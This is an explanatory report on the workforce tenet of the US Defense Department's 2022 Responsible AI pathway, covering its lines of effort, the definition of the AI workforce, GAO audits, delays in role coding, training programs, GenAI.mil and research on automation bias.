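# The AI Workforce Tenet of the US Defense Department's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy

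## What the workforce tenet says and where it came from

The AI workforce tenet is the last of the six parts of the US Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), or "the pathway" for short. The pathway is the department's plan for responsible artificial intelligence (AI), which the department defines as designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five ethical principles. The tenet covers the people who build, buy, test and use AI for the department. It contains a one-sentence description, a goal, and thirteen tasks for identifying, training, recruiting and keeping those people.

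### From principles to a plan

The department adopted its AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. No other military had formally adopted such principles before, according to *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), an announcement by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI.

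The first principle, "responsible", requires personnel to exercise judgment and care and to remain answerable for the AI they develop and use. "Equitable" commits the department to reducing unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant people understand the technology and how it was developed, and that auditors can examine the methods and data. A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested within those uses throughout its life. A "governable" system lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles cover AI of any scale, in both weapons and business software.

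None of this assigned work to any particular office. The Department of Defense (2021) began to do so on 26 May, in a memorandum from its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks. She reaffirmed the five principles and set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice: governance; warfighter trust; the AI product and acquisition lifecycle; requirements validation (checking that the department's requirements for a system include responsible AI); a responsible AI ecosystem of allies, companies and universities; and the AI workforce.

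Hicks assigned the drafting to a Responsible AI Working Council. Its members were colonels, navy captains and civilians of similar grade from the military departments, the Joint Staff and many offices, including personnel, acquisition and the general counsel. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which CDAO absorbed in 2022, coordinated the work. The JAIC was also supposed to train the council's members within thirty days of their appointment, using its Responsible AI Champions pilot as the model.

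The council had 150 days to finish, so the pathway was due on 23 October 2021. Hicks signed it on 15 June 2022, almost eight months late, and the department published it a week later. The memorandum also gave the council until 1 October 2021 to present a talent management framework and identify the skills the department would need for "a cadre of RAI experts and an RAI-literate workforce" (RAI is the department's abbreviation for responsible AI). The pathway includes a study of which additional skills responsible AI requires, which suggests that the earlier exercise had not settled the question.

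### The description and the goal

The tenet's description did not change between the memorandum and the pathway. It opens with "Build, train, equip, and retain an RAI-ready workforce" and then covers talent planning, recruitment, education and training. It does not define "RAI-ready" or provide a way to tell when the department has such a workforce.

The goal that the pathway added is more specific. *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (Smith, 2022), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reproduces its wording. All members of the AI workforce are to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development process, and the operational methods" that apply to implementing responsible AI. The understanding required depends on a person's duties, for which the goal refers to the department's 2020 AI Education Strategy.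 That strategy sorts personnel into six archetypes, or groups with similar training needs. The rest of the goal concerns a shared understanding across the department, a culture that supports responsible AI, and strategies to recruit and retain the people the department has trained.

The tenet's central phrase comes almost word for word from the "traceable" principle, under which "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of technology, development processes, and operational methods". The tenet replaces "relevant personnel" with all members of the AI workforce and ties the depth of understanding to each person's duties. It also refers to operational methods for implementing responsible AI, where the principle referred to methods for AI capabilities in general. It omits the other half of the principle, on auditable methods, data sources and documentation, which concerns systems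 more than staff.

The workforce tenet is more important than its place at the end of the list might suggest. If the people around a system do not understand how it works and how its developers made it, the department has not met one of its own five principles, even if the system is well documented. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lends some support to this view. It compared the department's terms with a draft vocabulary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, and recommended adapting "equitable", "reliable" and "governable" to the institute's terms. It recommended keeping only "responsible" and "traceable", the two principles whose definitions mention personnel, because they were unique to the department's context and mission.

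### How a line of effort works

The pathway's tasks are called lines of effort. Each has a number, whose first digit identifies its tenet, and one or more offices with primary responsibility for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 64 lines in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen of them, about a fifth, belong to the workforce tenet.

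According to GAO, CDAO provides guidance and policy, and the department's components carry out much of the work. A component is any organisation within the department, such as a military department, a combatant command or a defence agency. The components must also find their own money, staff and expertise for their lines of effort. Where the pathway gives no deadline, the responsible offices set their own.

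The workforce lines fall into three groups. Smith's slides and a Breaking Defense news report on the plan's release, *Pentagon’s long-awaited ‘Responsible AI’ pathway highlights flexibility, ‘trust’*, describe the main tasks in the first two groups.

| Group | Lines | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Talent management | 6.1.1 to 6.1.5 | A way to identify and track AI expertise across the department, using standard personnel codes; an analysis of missing skills; career fields and pathways; recruiting and keeping AI experts |
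| Training | 6.2.1 to 6.2.5 | Updates to standard curricula; AI ethics awareness training, similar to the department's existing cyber awareness course; extension of the Responsible AI Champions program to the whole department |
| Communities and professional development | 6.3.1 to 6.3.3 | Professional communities and the continuing development of staff |

The tracking task under talent management has to come before much of the rest. A component that cannot identify which of its people work on AI will struggle to decide who needs a course, and it cannot count how many of those people leave. Tracking them depends on changes to personnel systems, which CDAO cannot make just by issuing a policy paper.

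### How binding the lines are

The workforce lines are weak instructions. None has a completion date, although Hicks's 2021 memorandum had called for actions with timelines and, where applicable, metrics. Several require an office only to "explore" an option, "recommend" a course of action or "participate" in something that others run, and an office can do any of these without anyone becoming better trained.

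Line 1.2.3, under the governance tenet, sets a six-month time limit. The workforce section has no comparable limit, although some of its tasks, such as the analysis of missing skills, have an obvious end point and would have suited a date.

The pathway itself contains a possible defence of its loose drafting. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, it warns that responsible AI "will not succeed with a set of rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements", because needs vary with a technology's maturity and the context of its use. That is a good reason to let testers treat a logistics forecast and a targeting aid differently, but a much weaker one for leaving the date off a plan to count the department's AI experts.

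The task of defining and identifying the AI workforce had no deadline or funds of its own, which made it easy to postpone. In a later audit, GAO recommended that CDAO establish a timeline for the remaining steps. The department only partially agreed. In August 2024 it produced a plan to assign codes to the emerging AI work roles by September 2026, more than four years after Hicks signed the pathway, and said it would need more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

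### Two tenets about training

The second tenet, warfighter trust, also covers training, so it is easy to confuse with the workforce tenet. Its goal, in the wording that Smith reproduced, is for system operators to reach "justified confidence" in AI capabilities. The confidence must be justified because an operator who trusts a faulty system too much is as much of a problem as one who refuses to use a sound one. The tenet combines education with testing, live monitoring and feedback from users. Unlike the workforce tenet, it also requires vendors to supply training on a particular system before the department fields it.

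Both the warfighter trust tenet and the workforce tenet would apply to an intelligence analyst who uses Maven, the department's system for detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video. The warfighter trust tenet covers her training on Maven itself, including its limits and how it tends to fail. The workforce tenet covers what she should know about AI in general for her job, and it would still apply if she moved to another post and stopped using Maven. It also covers people who don't operate any AI system, such as a contracting officer who buys one.

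A program office can write vendor training into a contract and refuse delivery without it. Breaking Defense reported that the pathway's planned acquisition toolkit would include standard contract language for requesting training and documentation from vendors. Such contracts don't cover general education, so the department has to provide it out of its own budgets and its staff's working hours.

### The pathway's standing in 2026

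No public document up to early December 2026 withdraws or replaces the pathway. The best evidence that it remains in force is GAO's October 2026 report, which describes the division of duties between CDAO and the components in the present tense and attributes it to the pathway. CDAO was also still tracking progress in April 2026, when its records showed 29 of the 64 lines incomplete, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report by the small news site Bot Mutiny. GAO recorded that CDAO's November 2023 data and AI adoption strategy superseded the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy, but did not list the pathway as superseded.

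The official meaning of responsible AI has changed. In 2022 CDAO called it "a journey to trust" and listed its components as ethical guidelines, testing standards, accountability checks, guidance on use, fitting systems to their human users, and safety. Almost all of these concern the department's own conduct. The Department of War (2026), as the department now calls itself, shifted the emphasis in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. In a section on clarifying responsible AI, the secretary ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military uses. He gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity and the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

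These rules govern what the department buys, and the passage does not address the training or judgment of its personnel. The memorandum's paragraph on talent requires every component to submit hiring and talent development plans within 60 days, a firmer deadline than any in the thirteen workforce lines, but it does not mention responsible AI. The memorandum also does not mention the AI Ethical Principles or the pathway.

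Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the department means to eliminate, which goes further than the strategy's text. The secretary's list of areas to clear of blockers covers data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies" that slow experimentation and fielding. Responsible AI has its own section. Two provisions could still lead to the pathway being changed or waived. The secretary ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, without setting a date, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The pathway is department policy and has no statutory force of its own. The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, who has also overseen CDAO since August 2025.

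The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) added to the pressure in June. It rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, an earlier order on AI, and required the department to update all relevant policies. It keeps some of the old vocabulary, requiring AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which is close to "reliable" and "governable". Commanders remain accountable for lawful use. The only reference to bias is a ban on embedding "ideological bias". The order also required the department and the intelligence agencies to develop an AI for National Security Curriculum within 120 days, to teach personnel to use AI in line with guidance and to know its capabilities and limitations. The curriculum overlaps with the training half of the workforce tenet and could in time replace it, though the order does not mention the pathway.

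Procurement officials have continued in the same direction. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported an October memo to acquisition leaders supporting President Donald Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". GAO still defined responsible AI that month as the approach that implements the AI Ethical Principles, so both meanings are now in use. The January strategy and the June order also provide for classified annexes, which could contain a change to the pathway.

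In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CDAO, the lead office, became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change of terms did not alter existing AI regulations, and that the office's head said existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". CDAO's duties under the pathway have presumably passed to the renamed office. Outsiders will find it harder to learn who is responsible for those duties, since by late November the leadership page of the office's website listed only two officials.

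## Who counts as the AI workforce

The workforce tenet sets a training goal for the AI workforce without defining who belongs to it. Two department schemes could supply a definition. One is the AI Education Strategy's six archetypes, which cover the whole department. The other is the Cyber Workforce Framework, the department's catalogue of digital jobs. Since September 2022 it has included five AI work roles, which describe a few kinds of specialist and which personnel offices can attach to positions as codes.

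### The six archetypes

Congress ordered the *DoD AI Education Strategy* in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, but asked only about service members in relevant occupations. The department widened the strategy to include reservists, civilian employees and all career fields, because technical and non-technical staff have to work together to deliver AI. The strategy is still in use. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a web page for components, lists it as a resource.

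| Archetype | Role | Example job | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Senior executives and general officers who set the direction for AI | Director of the Defense Health Agency | Under 1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Drive AI | Managers who choose, buy and oversee AI tools | Program manager | 4,000–40,000 | 41,000–150,000 |
| Create AI | Technical experts who build, test and deploy AI | Test and evaluation engineer | 3,000–32,000 | 13,000–51,000 |
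| Embed AI | Technicians who work beside users, fix basic faults and send data back to developers | Information technician | 20,000–100,000 | Unknown |
| Facilitate AI | People who explain users' needs to developers and fit AI tools into daily work | User experience designer | 20,000–101,000, plus an unknown number of product owners | 40,000–201,000 |
| Employ AI | End users of AI tools | Intelligence analyst | Over 100,000 | Over 100,000 |

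The department estimated sizes in five bands, from "very small" (under 1,000) to "very large" (over 100,000), using 2017 figures. For Drive, Create and Facilitate AI, the table gives the sum of the department's separate estimates for the job groups within each archetype. The estimates are rough and include people the department could train for a role as well as those who already do it, so they indicate how many people might need a course but are a poor guide to how many AI staff the department has.

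The strategy also lists eight competency areas:

- foundational concepts
- AI applications
- responsible AI
- data management and visualisation
- mathematics and statistics
- software development and coding
- AI enablement, which includes AI design
- AI delivery, which includes the effect of AI on military strategy and doctrine

Each archetype needs some of these areas, each at one of three levels. People at the basic level know the subject and can do tasks on their own. Those at the intermediate level handle standard practice well and can mentor basic users. Advanced staff are skilled enough that others admire, imitate and learn from them. The levels apply to each area separately, so the same person might need advanced coding but only basic knowledge of AI delivery.

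Line 6.1.2 concerns whether these competencies are enough for responsible AI. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because the department put ethical issues under responsible AI but possible biases and technical weaknesses under AI applications. Bias is the subject of the "equitable" principle, and people who do not know a system's weaknesses will struggle to keep it "reliable" or "governable". Someone could in theory master the responsible AI area and still know little about much of what the principles require. The strategy's learning outcomes also omit ethical AI for the Employ AI archetype, which covers most of the department, though they mention it in some form for five others.

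The department does not appear to have published an answer to line 6.1.2. In March 2023, CDAO officials told GAO they were starting work on an AI competency model, an obvious place to record any extra skills. By November they had dropped the idea and said the field was changing rapidly.

### The five work roles

Most personnel codes describe a person's occupation. The department codes civilians by occupational series, which OPM defines for the whole federal government (data science is series 1560), and each military service has its own codes for its members. A separate work role code describes what the person in a position does, whatever their job title. An operations researcher and a computer scientist who both build machine learning models could therefore have the same work role code.

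GAO described the five AI roles as follows.

| Code | Work role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 623 | AI/Machine Learning Specialist | Designs, develops and modifies AI applications and tools |
| 672 | AI Test and Evaluation Specialist | Tests whether AI systems are robust, secure, responsible and trustworthy, and reports concerns to leaders |
| 733 | AI Risk and Ethics Specialist | Educates people who develop AI, and assesses technical and societal risks from acquisition or design through to use |
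| 753 | AI Adoption Specialist | Supports the people who use AI tools |
| 902 | AI Innovation Leader | Sets an organisation's vision and plan for AI, and leads its policy and doctrine on AI use |

Role 733 is the framework's closest match to a responsible AI job, but other specialists share the work. Testers have to check that a system is responsible, and DoD's *Core KSATs* lists keeping up with the AI Ethical Principles among the tasks and skills for what appears to be role 753. An organisation that had filled the other roles but had no ethics specialist would still have some people whose formal duties include responsible AI.

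Staff of the department's chief information officer developed the roles through eight focus groups with AI and data experts from 14 organisations, followed by two surveys. The Cyber Workforce Management Board then approved the results. The entry for role 623 has 21 tasks and 50 statements of knowledge, skill or ability, including choosing ways to measure the risks of AI.

Before the new roles existed, an employee with a talent for AI had to look for a job in finance or computer science and use that talent there. "There's no position coded specifically for you," said Palmieri, then CDAO's deputy head, in an article on the 315th Airlift Wing's website. She expected the new roles to make AI jobs easier for both staff and outsiders to find.

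The boundary of the specialist group is a little uncertain. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, a set of slides from March 2026 (Isnor, 2026), placed the five AI roles and six data roles in a "Data/AI" group under CDAO. One of the data roles is data scientist, but the AI Education Strategy put data scientists in Create AI with the engineers who build AI. A count of AI specialists therefore depends on whether it includes the data roles.

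### Where the two schemes diverge

The AI Education Strategy treats the archetypes as an aid to planning courses and rules out adding them to civilian personnel systems. The tenet's training goal nevertheless relies on them, while line 6.1.1 calls for standard personnel codes. The codes now available identify work roles, not archetypes, so checking progress towards the training goal would require a separate record of each person's archetype. The education strategy asked the JAIC to develop skills assessments for placing individuals in archetypes, which could have supplied that record.

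The phrase "AI workforce" can therefore refer to a small group of specialists or to nearly everyone. The chief information officer's slides allow a rough estimate of the specialist group. According to Isnor, three older groups in the framework (cybersecurity, IT and supporting roles) contain about 90% of its people. The other 10% are data and AI specialists, software engineers, cyber operators and cyber intelligence staff. Gorak (2025), in *DoD Cyber Talent Management*, put the framework's military and civilian positions at 175,000. If the proportions are similar for positions, the four smaller groups together have about 17,500. That figure is probably too low, because the department had not finished coding AI positions. Even so, it is much smaller than Employ AI, which the department describes as the majority of its workforce.

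Suppose a civilian contracting officer at an Army command is buying software that predicts when helicopter parts will fail. The AI Education Strategy lists contracting officers under Drive AI, as acquisitions managers, so she should learn what AI technology industry can offer and how AI contracts may differ from others, for instance by charging per use.

The contracting officer seems to fit none of the five AI work roles. She does not build or test the software, support its users, write the command's AI plan or assess the software's risks to society. The framework also has five acquisition roles, such as program manager and IT program auditor, but contracting officer is not among them. A report on training for staff with AI codes would not show whether she had ever taken a course. Yet she may have to write vendor training and documentation into the contract, and operators depend on both.

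Congress defined the acquisition workforce in a 1990 law and made the department identify the positions in it, so the department could also use those records to teach every contracting officer the basics. That would be expensive, because the strategy put civilian acquisitions managers at between 20,000 and 100,000, and an occupational code does not show which of them buy AI. A good solution would probably use work role codes for specialists and existing occupational codes for everyone else, with a published table linking both to the archetypes. The department could start the table from the strategy's appendices, which already give example occupations for each archetype.

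### What GAO found in 2023

GAO audited how the department managed its AI workforce from January 2022 to December 2023, after the House Armed Services Committee asked for a review. Its auditors read laws, strategies and plans, and interviewed officials from OPM, the five military services, several central offices and six organisations that do AI work. They chose the six partly because of favourable assessments of their use of AI, so those organisations' answers do not represent the whole department.

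The audit drew on earlier research by the JAIC, which interviewed people from 16 organisations in the department in September 2021. Eleven of the organisations cited the lack of a definition of the AI workforce as a reason they had not begun a strategy for it. They had an interest in blaming headquarters for the delay, so their answers do not prove that a definition would have led all eleven to begin one. But the interviews do show that the department knew of the problem nine months before Hicks signed the pathway.

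Some organisations had found their own ways to identify staff with AI skills. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency added AI skills to its personnel records, so that managers could use a word search to find people who had them. The Air Force created six markers for enlisted personnel with AI training or experience. These methods may work well enough within each organisation, but nobody can add their results together to get a total for the department.

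The JAIC also surveyed civilians who said they did AI work, and 93 of 110 replied. More than a quarter of the respondents were operations researchers. Others were computer scientists, IT specialists and meteorologists, which suggests that a search by job title would miss many people. The results cannot be generalised, because the JAIC had no complete list of AI staff from which to draw a sample. It had drafted a working definition of AI talent, based on a person's ability to do AI tasks, but the department never formally adopted it.

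CDAO identified five steps that remained:

1. Load the codes for the five work roles into personnel and manpower systems.
2. Decide which tasks and skills in each role are essential.
3. Make CDAO a voting member of the Cyber Workforce Management Board.
4. Update the department's guidance on the cyber workforce.
5. Set the qualifications that people need for each role.

CDAO had not assigned responsibility for these steps or set a timeline, though its officials had briefed other organisations in 2022 and early 2023 on what they might have to do. GAO concluded that, until the department finished the steps, it could not accurately assess its AI workforce or forecast how many people it would need.

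The department partially agreed with GAO's recommendations to assign responsibility and set a timeline, but objected that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series and had put some of the steps in the wrong order. GAO denied confusing the two and said the department had not explained that objection. GAO did remove its examples of specific steps from the recommendations to give the department more flexibility.

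CDAO officials also said they had delayed because they wanted the department's definition to match OPM's. OPM was preparing guidance on classifying AI jobs after deciding against a separate AI occupation. GAO answered that the department could start at once, because OPM expected to finish in 2023 and the department thought updating its own guidance could take until January 2025. OPM then missed its date, which undercut GAO's prediction but gave the department more reason to follow its advice, since waiting would have lost still more time. The department had also objected that work roles and occupational series are separate processes. If so, it could have loaded work role codes without waiting for OPM.

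### Whether too many offices were responsible

The pathway gives six offices primary responsibility for line 6.1.1, which may have contributed to the delay because each could reasonably have expected another to start. Congress had already spread the work further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), section 909 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 gave a chief digital recruiting officer and the department's chief human capital officer duties that include defining AI work roles.

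GAO put the responsibility on CDAO instead of offering this explanation. CDAO's rank in the secretary's office allowed it to assign tasks to the heads of other components. Some sharing was also unavoidable, because the department draws its cyber workforce data from ten separate manpower and personnel systems.

For the older cyber roles, by comparison, the chief information officer set up the framework to meet the requirements of a 2015 law, and personnel offices across the department finished coding the roles. The long list of offices in line 6.1.1 probably made it easier to put off dividing up the work, but the lack of a leader who used the available authority looks like the more important cause.

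### Progress since the audit

In August 2024 the department fully accepted GAO's recommendation to assign responsibility. It promised guidance to identify chief digital and AI officers in the components, and said each military service and component would name a manager for its data, analytics and AI workforce. It expected to finish by the end of March 2027. In September 2025 GAO still listed this recommendation and the one on a timeline as open.

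The department does not appear to have announced whether it met its September 2026 date for coding the work roles. In January 2025 Gorak marked the coding of the older cyber roles as complete and the extension to data and AI roles as still to do. The older roles took five years to code, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. At the same pace, the coding of the AI roles would be finished in September 2027. The work could go faster because the data systems can already accept the new codes.

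CDAO had earlier set itself the target of "coding 50% of the Total Force" during 2025, according to its web page *DoW Digital Workforce*. Read literally, this means half of all service members, reservists and civilian employees, far more people than the entire cyber workforce. CDAO more likely meant half of the positions that involve data, analytics or AI, but the target does not make clear who belongs to that group. CDAO has not published a result.

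The codes can affect hiring. In September 2025 the department exempted all positions in the Cyber Workforce Framework from a civilian hiring freeze that had begun in February. A manager with an AI vacancy outside the framework would presumably have needed another exemption.

Work on guidance and qualifications is also late. The DoW chief information officer's *DoD 8140 Readiness Bulletin* (December 2025) still cites the October 2020 version of the main directive, which the department had planned to update. By then, the officer's staff had published a new guide to assigning codes to positions, but their list of approved qualifications covered only cybersecurity, IT and supporting roles.

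According to Isnor, people in data and AI roles must meet the basic requirement by 15 February 2028, through a degree, training or a professional certificate. Components will apparently not have to report those qualifications until the cycle beginning in October 2027, more than five years after Hicks signed the pathway.

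## What personnel are to be taught about responsible AI

Eight of the tenet's thirteen lines deal with teaching. Lines 6.2.1 to 6.2.5 cover courses, and lines 6.3.1 to 6.3.3 cover training from outside the department and staff who teach their colleagues. Much of the method comes from the AI Education Strategy, which had already settled whom to teach first and who should teach them.

### The five training lines

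Line 6.2.1 calls for a common curriculum on AI's benefits, limits, risks and security. Components use that curriculum in their own courses under line 6.2.2. CDAO has the main responsibility for AI services such as training, according to GAO, but the military services run most of the schools and decide how students spend their time. A shared curriculum could stop two military services from teaching different meanings of "reliable" to people who will later work in the same command.

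The components still have a lot of freedom. The pathway tells them to make sure their policies and practices enable responsible AI, and describes its products as tools and guidance to help them. One school could add an hour on AI's limits to a leadership course and another could add a week, and both could reasonably say they had followed the guidance.

Line 6.2.3, on training standards for particular positions, depends on the work role codes. Work has moved faster in cybersecurity, where the department finished coding the roles earlier. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's office, announced that all cybersecurity roles would have AI "as a fundamental requirement in training". He put the whole cyber workforce at about 240,000 people.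 Adversaries are using AI to find software flaws and deceive staff, so this training may have more to do with defending networks than with the ethical principles.

Line 6.2.4 covers acquisition staff, such as a contracting officer buying software to predict when helicopter parts will fail. She needs to know enough to ask what data the vendor used, how often the software misses a failing part, and whether the Army can test it again after an update, but she doesn't need to know how to build a model.

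The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, was at least talking about the pathway within four months of its signing. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation Pathway* (Gardner, 2022) is a 20-minute podcast in which one of the university's professors of AI software engineering discusses the pathway with an acquisition manager from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The podcast is weak evidence of training, since nobody had to listen to it or show that they understood it.

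Line 6.2.5 raises the possibility of an annual AI ethics course, modelled on the department's cyber awareness training. Such a course would reach contracting officers without anyone first having to identify them as part of the AI workforce, which is an advantage given how long coding that workforce has taken. But under the tenet's goal, the understanding people need depends on their duties. A single short course for both generals and mechanics can't be tailored that way, so it could only be a first layer of training.

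### What the lines take from the AI Education Strategy

In the strategy, the Department of Defense planned to train senior leaders and product teams first. Senior leaders could change policies and culture, and their demand for AI would encourage everyone below them to adopt it. The product teams, made up of product managers and developers, would deliver the AI. End users would get training when they received a tool.

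There is a good case for this order. An analyst who takes a course on image recognition two years before she uses an image recognition tool will have forgotten much of the course by then, and the tool may have changed. However, the order leaves the largest group until last, and it works only if the department introduces AI tools gradually enough for trainers to keep up.

Under the strategy, central organisations would teach four of the six archetypes and the components would teach the other two. The department would buy most of the content from industry but make the responsible AI material itself. That seems sensible, because commercial providers can teach statistics well but are unlikely to know how the "governable" principle applies to a targeting aid. By February 2022, separate training documents existed for at least the Create, Drive, Embed and Employ archetypes, according to the Department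 of Defense's *Education & Training* web page, so the pathway's drafters had material to build on.

A few people with other duties would have to write any course material made in-house. A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible AI posts in CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO was unlikely to fill the others while it restructured, according to Bot Mutiny. The same small division organises the Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

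The course writers also need information from testers. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that good testing and evaluation can help operators understand a system's strengths and limits. Without test results, an instructor can tell analysts that image recognition sometimes fails, but not which conditions, such as fog or snow, often make a particular system fail.

### The early pilots

The department began carrying out the strategy in October 2020 with a pilot for 84 acquisition and requirements professionals. Requirements staff decide what a new system must be able to do, and acquisition staff buy it. The department described the pilot as an intensive program on AI technologies and how to define requirements and procure AI. It planned to use the outcomes and feedback to adapt the program quickly and extend it across the department.

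The students were well chosen, because a badly written requirement can affect everyone who later uses the system. The department does not appear to have published the pilot's results. A useful evaluation would have compared requirements documents the 84 students wrote before and after the course, or their contracts with those of colleagues who had not taken it.

The JAIC used other pilots to try out courses before passing them to larger institutions. Some came from the AI Accelerator, a partnership between the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Greg Allen, then the JAIC's head of policy and strategy, expected that "hundreds of thousands of folks" out of the department's nearly 3 million employees and service members would eventually get some form of AI training, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD*.

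### Champions and outside courses

The Responsible AI Champions program is also a form of training, although its lines, 6.3.1 and 6.3.2, come under communities and professional development. The pathway would spread the JAIC's pilot by having a central team train champions, who would then teach colleagues in their own organisations.

This method can reach many people. If a central team taught 50 champions a year and each taught 40 colleagues, 2,000 colleagues would learn something from the course without attending it. Champions can also use examples from their colleagues' work, which a central course can't easily do. A champion at a hospital could talk about software that reads scans, while one at a supply depot could talk about demand forecasts.

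But mistakes spread the same way. A champion who misunderstands the "traceable" principle will pass the error on to 40 people, and the central team may never hear about it. Most champions would presumably have other jobs too, and a busy commander may not give them time to teach. The program therefore needs to check what the people champions teach have learned, such as through a shared exercise that the central team marks.

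CDAO does not appear to have published the number of champions or said whether the program is still running. Components did designate or hire responsible AI leads, and CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first lines of effort to be completed. The leads' job is to support the other lines. They would be obvious people to train as champions, but a component can have a lead without having anyone who teaches responsible AI.

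Line 6.3.3 covers training from outside the department. This training is probably most useful for specialists, since universities and companies can update a technical course faster than a military school can. It is less useful for teaching the department's own principles, so specialists who take an outside course would still need some in-house training. A good outside qualification also makes it easier for specialists to leave for a better-paid job.

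### GenAI.mil and the baseline course

In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its personnel access to commercial generative AI, starting with Google's Gemini. The portal had 80,000 users that month and 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. By July it had almost 1.7 million.

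Under the AI Education Strategy, all of these people should have had training when they got the tool. That would have meant teaching more than 230,000 new users a month between December and June. Allen had expected to reach a few hundred thousand people in total.

The department's launch announcement offered all employees free training to build their confidence in using AI, but did not make attendance a condition of access. That aim is narrower than "justified confidence", the goal of the warfighter trust tenet. Training that only makes people more comfortable with a chatbot could worsen their judgment.

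Use of the portal has since grown, reaching about half a million "power users" by September 2026, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). The department had added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Someone who has learned where Gemini tends to go wrong may not know where Grok does, so general lessons about checking a model's work are now more valuable than instructions for one product.

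Those lessons need to cover tasks such as drafting reports to Congress. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described loading all the relevant papers into the system and having it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. According to ChatAI, another official, Jacob Glassman, said he had told a short-staffed team with a report to write to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can".

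The time saved could be valuable, because Congress asked for about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. But staff would have spent some of those 200 hours reading the papers, which is how they learn enough to notice a wrong figure or a missing problem. Someone who skips the reading needs another way to check the draft, such as tracing each number to its source or asking a colleague who knows the program what the draft leaves out. An ethics course that taught only the names of the five principles would not help that person much.

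A year after the portal opened, the department was still preparing compulsory AI training for everyone. In December 2026 Rebecca Morgan, director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's academy, said the department was creating some "very basic" but required AI training (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). This is the closest the department has come to the annual course in line 6.2.5. Morgan's academy teaches security, so the course may focus on topics such as which information staff can put into an AI tool.

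In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, Congress also gave the department one year to add material on AI's particular cybersecurity challenges to its mandatory annual cybersecurity training. The baseline course may be connected to that deadline. The requirement covers security, one of the four subjects in line 6.2.1, and the department could meet it without teaching anything about bias or when to overrule a system. The White House's AI for National Security Curriculum, which was due in October 2026, has a broader scope.

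### Whether training improves judgment

The AI Education Strategy's indicators are enrolments, test scores and student satisfaction. None of them measures what people do when they return to work. An officer could enjoy the course, get full marks and still approve every target that a system suggests. The strategy measures the first two of the four levels in a common scheme for evaluating training, which the American psychologist Donald Kirkpatrick introduced in 1959: students' reactions, what they learn, how they behave on the job, and the results for their organisation.

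Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, gives some reason to worry about a very basic course. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

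A short course could therefore move some people from mild distrust to too much trust. The experiment doesn't prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured the knowledge participants already had rather than teaching them, and people who had chosen to learn about AI may have differed in other ways. Their sample also came from the general public, and soldiers may behave differently when the stakes are real. Still, the result is a reason to test the baseline course before giving it to more than 3 million people.

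In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on cockpits and control rooms. They concluded that both experts and beginners show automation bias, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

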